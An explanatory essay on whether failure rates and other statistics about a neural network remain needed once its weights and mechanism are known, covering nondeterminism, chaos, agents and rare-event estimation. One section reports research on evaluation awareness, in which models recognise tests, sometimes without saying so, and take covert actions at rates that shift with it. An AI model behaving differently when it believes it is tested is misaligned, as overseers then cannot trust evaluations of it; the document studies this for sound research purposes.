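# Whether statistical descriptions of a trained neural network remain necessary when its mechanism is fully known

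## The question and the three grades of mechanistic knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training automatically adjusts until the function does some task well. After training, the numbers are fixed, so the network is a fully specified calculation. Yet the people who build, sell and regulate these networks mostly describe them with statistics, such as a failure rate of 0.1% of requests or a score of 87% on a test.

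*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes measuring outputs on test inputs as the default way to assess a deep learning system. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) likewise describes standardised tests, or benchmarks, as the most common way to assess language models, the networks that produce text. It is not obvious why someone who knows a network's whole calculation would need such figures. They might be a stopgap for people who do not yet understand the mechanism well enough, or a failure rate might serve a purpose that no amount of knowledge about the mechanism can serve.

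### The parts of a network

The weights are the numbers that training sets. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example, the formula y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N. The x's are the input, and each w is a weight, which one can picture as the strength of a connection between an input and the output.

Larger networks stack such sums in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them at once (a matrix multiplication), usually adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result goes to the next layer. Without the nonlinear step, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication and could do no more than the one-line formula. A network built only from such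 layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A network's architecture is how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. A forward pass is one trip of an input through all the layers, and activations are the intermediate numbers computed along the way.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its forward pass ends in a score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results gives a probability for each token, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called token sampling. A next-token probability of 0.3 is the exact result of arithmetic on one input, and it does not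 directly measure how often the network makes mistakes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, but that language models output probability distributions and have settings that control randomness.

The weights and the initial state determine a run. The initial state consists of the input or context, any stored memory, the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices) and the order of arithmetic.

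Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal features and computations that produce a trained network's outputs. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. The field has no settled standard for success, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

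### Laplace's demon

The suspicion that statistics are a mark of ignorance is much older than computers. Its best-known statement is from 1814, in the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that can carry out any analysis of these data. For this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past.

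Laplace concluded that the path of a single molecule of air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance. He wrote that "probability is relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge." He illustrated this with three urns, one holding only black balls and two holding only white. A person who does not know which is which should give a probability of one third to drawing black from urn C. On learning that urn A holds white balls, the person should raise this to one half, and on learning that B does too, to certainty, even though the contents of the urns have not changed.

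This easily leads to the view that anyone who knows the state and the laws has no use for probability. Laplace did not apply that view to humans, because he thought they would always remain infinitely far from the demon, and he wrote a book on probability for them. His reason does not apply to a neural network. Its laws are a file of weights, its state is a list of numbers, and an ordinary computer can do the analysis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who knew every fundamental particle and force and could manipulate each atom at will. *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (2025) states the deterministic premise bluntly: "once you know the wiring and weights, the net can't do anything else."

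The comparison with Laplace's demon is inexact in one respect. Laplace assumes that the demon knows the state of a universe that runs only once. A network runs millions of times from different initial states, and its weights don't specify which inputs users will send.

### Weight access, simulation ability, structural explanation

"Knowing the mechanism" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

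The first grade is weight access, which means having the architecture and every weight. Anyone who downloads an openly published model has it. The second is simulation ability, which means being able to compute the output for any given initial state by running the network. This also requires hardware. The third is structural explanation, which means knowing how the weights produce the behaviour well enough to answer questions about it without running every case.

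Ordinary software illustrates how much the grades differ. Suppose someone finds an undocumented program in machine code. She has every instruction and can step through them on any input. After a week, she realises that the program sorts lists. She then knows that the first item of the output will never exceed the last for any list, even one nobody has tried.

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah built a research programme on the comparison between neural networks and computer programs. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the contents of memory. Olah argues that nobody can learn what a network does by going through its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length.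 A program's code, however, is finite and often manageable in length, and it describes the program's behaviour on all inputs. A network's weights are also finite, and Olah hopes that people can learn to read them.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) were doubtful about this. They observed that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines well enough to teach them. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers have all of these weights and can compute any activation, so in one sense their description of the network is complete. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights. In the terms used here, researchers had the first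 two grades of knowledge in full but lacked the third.

That is testimony about what experts felt they understood, which may be more or less than they actually did. But the paper also contains a test. If people had a proper intermediate language for describing trained networks, they could write a powerful network directly in it, without training, which nobody could do in 2019. Philosophers have since made the same distinction. Millière and Buckner grant that one could in principle write out a language model as one giant composite function, but they hold that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

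Lillicrap and Kording also gave a reason to expect the third grade to remain unattainable, which is that some skills do not compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go. The rules of good play seem to form a long tail, so however many one has collected, the rest still carry a great deal of information. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has likewise absorbed facts about balloons that do not follow from any deep principle. Lillicrap and Kording cited work on shrinking image-recognition networks, which at that time could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and added that even the shrunken networks were not meaningfully readable.

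This counts more against a short explanation than against any explanation at all. Olah's counterexample is the operating system, a huge program that engineers can often understand eventually, and he warns his own field not to expect short answers. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether people could one day understand a network trained on images, and suggested that if this is impossible, people should look for a proof.

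Seven years later, the evidence comes from networks far smaller than theirs. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that carry out simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and did not fully understand it. Their standard is strict, since an explanation must yield an accurate estimate of how often the network is right, but it is close to what the definition of structural explanation requires.

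The same work complicates Lillicrap and Kording's test. ARC's researchers used what they learned about the 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3% of the time, to build a network by hand that reaches 99%. But they could not match most of the trained network's internal units to units in their own. So a person can know enough to write a working solution without knowing how a particular trained network arrives at its answers.

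### Statistical description and statistical inference

If the third grade is mostly missing, coarse summaries look attractive. Physicists predict the behaviour of a gas very well from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording discussed this analogy because neuroscientists like it, but they distrusted it. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the traces of a lifetime. They argued that a compact summary of a brain could not itself do what the brain does in a complicated world. A failure rate is more modest than the summaries they had in mind, because nobody expects it to perform the network's task.

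A statistical description is a statement about a population of runs, such as a mean, a rate or a distribution, however it was obtained. Statistical inference estimates such a quantity from a sample of observed runs. A census produces a description without inference because it counts the whole population, rather than estimating from a sample as an opinion poll does.

Statistical inference and description are easy to confuse in benchmark scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. A score of 87% on a thousand questions is then an estimate, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Someone who cares only about those thousand questions can treat the same 87% as a plain count with no sampling error, provided the model answers each question the same way every time. Full knowledge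 of a mechanism might well make inference unnecessary without replacing description, so showing that we can do without inference does not automatically show that we can do without description.

### A network small enough to write out

"Necessary" can also mean several things. A statistical description might be necessary to predict one run, to state a rate over many runs, to obtain that rate in feasible time, or to explain it. A toy case shows how these differ.

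A network that takes 20 bits as input and outputs yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A table with one row per input would describe its behaviour completely, and the outputs alone would fit in 131,072 bytes. Suppose one internal unit adds up the first ten bits, subtracts 9 and turns any negative result into zero, and the network outputs yes if the result is above zero. The output is then yes only when the first ten bits are all 1. The other ten bits can be anything, so the output is yes for 1,024 inputs. If "yes" is a mistake, the network fails on about 0.098% of its possible inputs.

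Predicting a single run does not require the failure rate. A person who has the 20 input bits can run the network or look up the row and know the answer with certainty. A forecaster who relied on the rate would predict "no failure" every time and miss every failure. But if the person knows only that the input will be random, 0.098% is the best available forecast of failure, and studying the weights further will not improve it.

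Stating a rate is a different task, and in a trivial sense it always requires a statistical description, because a rate is one. The toy case also shows that the table alone is not enough to determine the rate. The 0.098% figure counts every row equally. Suppose that in actual use each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the first ten are all 1 is then 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The weights and the table are unchanged, but the network fails more than 350 times as often. Calculating the rate therefore also requires a fact about the network's users, namely the input distribution, which is the probabilities with which different inputs reach the network.

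Computing the whole table is feasible here, taking about a second at a million runs per second. Sampling would be less reliable, because 1,000 randomly chosen inputs have a 38% chance of containing no failure. But every additional bit doubles the table, and with 100 bits the same machine would need some 4 × 10¹⁶ years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has around 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of a thousand tokens each. This growth hardly affects sampling, whose accuracy depends on the number of runs and the failure rate, not the length of the table. It may not affect deduction either. A person who has worked out that the network checks ten particular bits can write down 1/1,024 without running anything, whether the input has 20 bits or 100. That is a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the weights rather than generalised from sampled runs.

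Explaining the failure rate is harder than finding it. Pointing out that the network outputs yes on 1,024 rows only repeats the count. An explanation is that the network outputs yes only when ten bits are all 1, and each is 1 half the time. Knowing this also lets the network's owner predict what will happen when the input distribution shifts. Anyone can read this explanation off the toy network's weights, because they were chosen to be readable. Training does not select for readable weights. An MLP with 50 internal units would have 1,101 parameters and could produce exactly the same table with the check on ten bits spread across all of them. Its owner could compute every row in seconds and report the exact failure rate, and still have no idea why it had that value. Whether the rate itself explains anything, such as why a million random inputs produced close to 977 failures, depends on what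 counts as an explanation.

### The argument for redundancy

Laplace's thought, applied to networks with all of this in view, needs more than the fact that a network is a calculation. Spelled out, the case for dropping statistical descriptions once someone fully knows the mechanism runs like this:

1. The weights and the initial state together fix a single output, with no remaining element of chance.
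2. A failure rate is nothing over and above those single outputs. Any probability in it expresses somebody's ignorance, either of the mechanism or of the inputs to come.
3. The weights allow a shortcut, so that a person who holds them can get the rate with far less work than running the network on every input.
4. The shortcut is good enough to replace sampling: for the same amount of computing, an estimate deduced from the weights is at least as accurate as one from random runs.
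5. Interpretability research can supply structural explanations of the networks people actually use, language models included, from which their behaviour follows.
6. Once such an explanation is in hand, the rate explains nothing that the mechanism does not already explain.

Therefore, for anyone who fully knows the mechanism, statistical descriptions are unnecessary for predicting, for reporting and for explaining what the network does.

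## Whether weights and initial state fix a single output

The argument for redundancy starts from the premise that the weights and the initial state together fix a single output. This seems to conflict with the fact that a chatbot asked the same question twice will probably give two different answers. The weights are the same both times, so if the premise is true, something in the initial state must have differed.

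### Choosing a token with a seed

Token sampling is the most obvious reason that weights and initial state might not fix a single output. Suppose a language model has only two options for its next token, and its forward pass gives the first a score of 2.0 and the second a score of 1.0. Exponentiating the scores gives about 7.389 and 2.718, which add up to 10.107. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

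The software now needs a random number between 0 and 1. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the next step as a lookup on a line. The stretch from 0 to 0.731 stands for the first token, and the rest stands for the second. If the random number is 0.80, the output is the second token, even though it had the lower probability. But the 0.80 comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a seed into a series of numbers that look random. Anyone who restarts it from the same seed gets 0.80 again, and therefore the second token.

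Like every next-token probability, the 0.269 is a result of arithmetic, not a measure of anyone's ignorance, so Laplace's demon would compute the same number. Someone who doesn't know the seed can also use it as a forecast, and should then be 26.9% confident that the second token will come next. Once she learns the seed, her confidence should become 0% or 100%, but the computed probability remains 0.269.

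The selected token depends on the sampling settings and method as well as the seed. One setting is the temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before exponentiating. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4.0 and 2.0, the probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119, and the same draw of 0.80 selects the first token. The method can also change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that most modern serving software doesn't use the line. It adds a seeded random amount to each score and selects the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities, but the same seed can produce a different token.

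Small chances of sampling a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, and the draws are independent, the chance of getting the top token every time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The other 87% of runs include at least one different token, and each one changes the text from which the model computes all later probabilities. These percentages describe runs with many different seeds, since any single seed produces only one sequence of tokens.

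Hydari and Iqbal prove this by induction. They consider two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text so far, the same sampling method and random number generators in the same state. The same text gives the same probabilities, and the generators give the same draw, so both copies output the same token. Each copy adds that token to its text, both generators move to the same new state, and the argument applies again to the next token. They also supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, twice and samples 40 tokens from each copy with the same seed. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two outputs should be identical.

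The proof assumes that equal texts always produce equal scores. On the servers that run large models, this assumption often fails.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so it uses no random numbers. Commercial services still return different answers to the same prompt.

The reason is rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a program that shuffled and summed a list of eight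 numbers 10,000 times and produced 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputed a common explanation for why the order would change between two runs of the same prompt. The explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, which finish in an unpredictable order. The company argued that this is wrong for the forward pass of a language model. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits every time.

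They traced the variation to batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and the low-level GPU programs, or kernels, split up their additions differently depending on the batch size. Given the same set of requests, the server would return the same outputs. But a user's results depend on how busy the server is, and she can't see or control other people's requests.

To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless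 of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This is good evidence for the premise, because removing one suspected cause removed all of the variation. The delay before the first split also fits the explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a difference in the last bits can change the top token only when the two best scores are nearly tied, which they usually aren't. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) followed rounding errors through a model's layers and found that the early layers tend either to amplify a small error rapidly or to cancel it completely.

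That test covered only one prompt on one model, however, and later work found other ways the batch can affect the output. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that batch-invariant kernels don't help if the serving software still chooses between kernels based on the batch, because two kernels can compute the same sum and round it differently. With one popular serving program in its standard configuration, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. When Xin and colleagues also fixed the kernel choices in advance, runs of two models with sampling switched on repeated bit for bit from their seeds, even in different batches. This satisfies the condition for Hydari and Iqbal's proof.

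Making a model repeat its outputs exactly slows it down, but the slowdown seems to be shrinking. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the better of its two deterministic versions. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a major Chinese developer, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and use, with what the company calls minimal overhead. However, new software is not automatically batch-invariant. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, checked 83 released artifacts from the field of AI-written kernels and confirmed that 19 lacked this property.

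Rounding also matters when sampling is on, because it shifts the probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) emphasises. In the two-token example, the boundary between the tokens lies at 0.731. If a different batch moved it by 0.0001, the same seed would give a different token only when the draw fell in that gap, about once in 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider and an independent checker who shared a seed agreed on over 98% of tokens, with numerical noise accounting for the rest. But the checker worked from the provider's text at every position, so one disagreement couldn't affect later comparisons. Two copies that each continued from their own text would diverge after a disagreement. If they agreed on 99% of tokens, only about 13% of their 200-token answers would match throughout, by the same arithmetic as before.

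Some models' outputs depend on the batch for a reason unrelated to rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Karvonen and colleagues note that when these sub-networks have limited capacity, the other requests in the batch can affect which ones a token reaches. Even with perfect arithmetic, one user's answer would then depend partly on other users' requests. Xin and colleagues explicitly base their guarantee on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

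The rest of the serving software can also change the output. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at the AI company Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Someone who used correct software to predict those answers from the weights, prompt and seed would have been wrong.

### Recurrent networks and chaos

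"Initial state" has so far referred to several different things. In a recurrent network, it literally means the first list of activations the network holds. At every step, the network computes a new list from the old one and any new input, always with the same weights.

Some of these networks are chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two starting lists grow exponentially. The standard measure of this growth is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories diverge. A negative exponent means that they converge. If the exponent is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) per step, a difference doubles at each step. An error of one part in ten million then becomes as large as the activations themselves after about 23 steps, since 2²³ is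 about 8.4 million. Making the initial error a billion times smaller would delay this by only about 30 steps.

Training can remove a network's sensitivity to small differences along one trajectory but leave it elsewhere. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) studied ten recurrent networks with random connections and measured an average Lyapunov exponent of about 7.1 per second before training, so differences doubled roughly every tenth of a second. After researchers trained the networks to follow a particular trajectory, nine of the ten no longer amplified small differences along it. Once the trained stretch ended, the average exponent was positive again, and eight of the ten networks were chaotic. A negative exponent covers only infinitesimal differences, and *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) warns that a network can recover from those and still end up in a different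 state after a larger disturbance.

A chaotic digital network is as predictable as any other for someone who has an exact copy of its state and repeats exactly the same arithmetic. Chaos is the usual reason for thinking that determinism is of little practical use. The molecules of a gas may follow exact laws, but a physicist has to measure their positions, every measurement has some error, and collisions amplify the error until the forecast is worthless. The state of a digital network is a finite list of bits, which a computer can copy without error, so there is no measurement error to amplify. A chaotic network is still unpredictable for someone with a slightly inaccurate copy of its state, or with a simplified model of the network that is off by one part in ten million.

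The second condition is that the arithmetic must be exactly the same. Changing how cases are batched can change the rounding, and a chaotic system amplifies the difference. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly fed a small language model's output back into it as continuous numbers rather than as chosen tokens. The researchers ran each case twice from the same start and changed only how they grouped the cases into batches. Of 192 chaotic cases, 190 drifted more than 1% apart, at close to the step that the Lyapunov exponent implied. Of 192 cases that had settled into a repeating cycle, 182 stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps. In the chaotic cases, rounding alone led to different results from identical weights and starting numbers.

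Ordinary text generation is also a loop, since each token becomes part of the next input, but choosing a token stabilises the text. If a rounding difference doesn't change which token scores highest, the text stays exactly the same. This helps explain why 1,000 answers about Feynman could agree for 102 tokens. When a rounding difference does change the token, the text differs by a whole word.

### Agents

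A different word matters more when it leads to an action. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's instructions, for example by running a command or searching a database, and then shows the model the result. Hydari and Iqbal define an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools and the environment, which includes files, databases, web pages, the clock and other people. In each round, the model produces text, the program turns it into an action, and the environment returns a result that depends on the action and on the environment's condition at that moment. That result becomes part of the state for the next round.

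Their example is an agent that handles a refund dispute. A difference of a few tokens can decide whether it looks up the order or passes the case to a human, and the two runs may never converge afterward. Even if the agent takes the same action twice, it may get different results because someone has updated the order in the meantime, which fixing the random seed can't prevent.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents vary from run to run. They gave 500 software bugs to agents built from three models and two surrounding programs, at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. At temperature zero, one agent fixed between 19.8% and 25.2% of the bugs, depending on the run. Runs still differed at temperature zero, but the differences began later. For one model, the median position of the first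 differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th.

The variation affects individual tasks even more than totals. At its normal temperature, one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts at a task, it had a 52.9% chance of succeeding at least once and a 15.5% chance of succeeding every time, so about 37% of sets of five attempts contained both a success and a failure. For those tasks, the weights and the task description didn't fix the outcome.

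In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first began a sentence about searching for a particular piece of code, and the second began one about checking the source code generally. The first run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Neither run had used a tool before they split, so a changing environment can't have been the cause, and rounding is the most likely explanation. Longer office tasks can produce even larger gaps. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that earned 19 of 28 points in one run of an expense task and none in another.

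### What the state has to include

The weights, prompt and seed therefore do not fix a single output. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model's weights and code, the deployment (the serving software, the GPUs and how they share the work), the choice of kernels and the condition of the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of GPUs and the numerical precision can each change a model's answers at temperature zero, so the deployment belongs on the list. The list must also include the activations for a recurrent network and the environment for an agent.

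| Part of the state | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|
| Full context, including hidden instructions, memory and retrieved documents | Save the exact text and reuse it |
| Sampling method, settings and the generator's current position | Reset the generator to the same point |
| Software version, numerical precision, type and number of GPUs | Keep one version on one kind of machine |
| Other requests in the batch | Use batch-invariant kernels and fix the choice between them |
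| Activations of a recurrent network | Copy every bit |
| An agent's environment | Take snapshots, or record what the tools return |

If the state includes all of this, the premise holds for digital networks. In the experiments with batch-invariant kernels, the outputs did not vary. But few people have access to the whole state. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can have it, or can use kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. A customer of a commercial service usually can't, even if the company publishes the weights, because the state includes other customers' requests.

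Agents that deal with the outside world are harder still to predict. Their owner can record every tool result and use the recording to repeat a past run exactly, but she can't predict the next run from it, because the database may have changed and a customer may reply differently. The recording also stops being useful as soon as the agent takes a new action, because it contains no result for that action.

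## Failure rates and what their probabilities mean

The owner of an agent can't predict its next run from a recording, partly because she doesn't know what the next customer will write. The same problem arises when someone asks how often even the simplest network fails.

### A rate needs an input distribution

Suppose a company's customer-service model gives wrong answers to 2% of questions in Portuguese and 0.05% of those in English. If 2.6% of the questions are in Portuguese, the model fails on about 0.1% of all questions. If the company then expands into Brazil and the Portuguese share rises to 40%, the model fails on 0.83% of all questions, even though its weights haven't changed.

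*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model, given that query and a random seed, produces a particular behaviour, such as a wrong answer. If P(x) is the probability that query x arrives and p(x) is its elicitation probability, the failure rate is the sum of P(x) × p(x) over all queries. The weights and the sampling settings fix every p(x), but P(x) depends on the users.

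The argument that a rate belongs to a network together with an input distribution therefore runs like this:

1. A failure rate is the sum, over all inputs, of the probability that the input arrives times the probability that the network fails on it.
2. Two groups of users can send the same network different inputs, in proportions that give different sums.
3. Anything that the weights fix by themselves is the same for both groups.

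Therefore the weights do not fix the failure rate by themselves.

The second premise has exceptions. A network that never fails has a failure rate of zero for any users, and no network's failure rate can exceed its highest elicitation probability. Proving such a limit from the weights would require no knowledge of the users.

Language models also complicate the claim that weights contain no input distribution, because a language model is itself a probability distribution over text. Its owner could generate prompts with the model and compute how often it fails on them. That rate would depend only on the weights and the sampling settings. But it could differ from the failure rate on customers' prompts, because customers may not write the way the model does.

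### A demon who also knows the users

Laplace's demon knows the state of the whole universe, including the users, so it could work out every question that they will send tomorrow. It could run the network on all 10 million questions and count 10,000 failures. It would then know with certainty, and without sampling, that the failure rate is 0.1%.

Like a census, this removes the need for statistical inference but not for statistical description. The count follows from the list of results and adds no information to it, so the argument for redundancy is correct that the rate in a finished population is nothing over and above the individual outputs. But a manager deciding how many people to hire to handle complaints needs the total, and she can't get it from a list of 10 million results until someone adds them up.

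The demon also needed to know far more than the network's mechanism, because it had to know everything about the customers that affects their questions. A person who knows everything about a network may know no more than usual about the people who use it, so for her the failure rate is a forecast as well as a summary.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Someone in that position can estimate the rate from a sample. Suppose she draws 3,000 requests independently from the same distribution as real use, runs the network on each and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives an r of about 0.1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is her 95% upper bound. When no run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.

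The 95% means that someone who always reports bounds this way will report one below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. That claim would also require an estimate of how likely different rates were before the test.

At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. Her clean test is compatible with that rate, and also with no failures ever. To lower the bound to one failure a day, she would need about 30 million clean runs, or three days of real use.

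It matters a great deal that the runs are independent. If her 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts with 100 seeds each, she has learned a lot about those 30 prompts and little about any others. At temperature zero, on software that repeats its results exactly, 100 runs of one prompt all give the same output, so they count as one observation.

This calculation doesn't use the weights, so the bound would be the same if we couldn't inspect the network. That is the great strength of sampling, but it is also a weakness, because all the information has to come from the sample.

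### When the sample misleads

The most obvious mistake is to test on one kind of input and deploy on another. If a model answers 3,000 English questions without failing, that gives no bound on its failure rate for Portuguese ones. People may also change the inputs deliberately. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that failures that look negligible during training can become much more common when people write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

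Even when the inputs don't change, a small sample will probably miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs takes 10 million runs, on average, to appear. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls direct sampling highly inefficient for such events. Its method generates many answers side by side and uses the model's internal activations to identify the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. It periodically shifts computation towards these answers by copying them. As in other methods of this family, each copy is given less weight so that the copying doesn't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and more reliable estimates on safety-related tasks. The method uses some information about the mechanism, but it still relies on sampling.

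A third problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is that a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer for all six models tested. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

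*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. It also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the newer model mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one, so a tester who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

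Statistically, this is another case of changed inputs. Suppose a model fails on one in 200 ordinary prompts but never on prompts that look like tests. A sample of only test-like prompts will contain no failures, however large it is. As the sample grows, the calculated upper bound on the failure rate will keep shrinking, far below the true rate of 0.5% on ordinary prompts. In the Brazilian case, anyone can see which language a question is in, but here a tester may not know which features of her prompts make them look like tests. Access to the network's internals can help with inference in this case, because a probe may reveal a difference between the sample and real use that nobody noticed in the text.

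### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues studied rare failures in isolation by drawing test and deployment queries from the same distribution. They noted that a pass-or-fail test discards information. If 1,000 queries about chlorine gas all lead to refusals, the tester records 1,000 zeros, even though one query might have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing instructions and another one in a billion. A single forward pass can show such differences because it gives the probability that the model would reply to a query with a particular sentence.

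The forecast uses only the largest of these elicitation probabilities. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. From the riskiest of 100 queries to the riskiest of 1,000, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.2% (an exponent of 2.67), and the riskiest of 100,000 should have one of about 1.7% (an exponent of 1.78).

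In the full version, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the plot is a straight line.

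They tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

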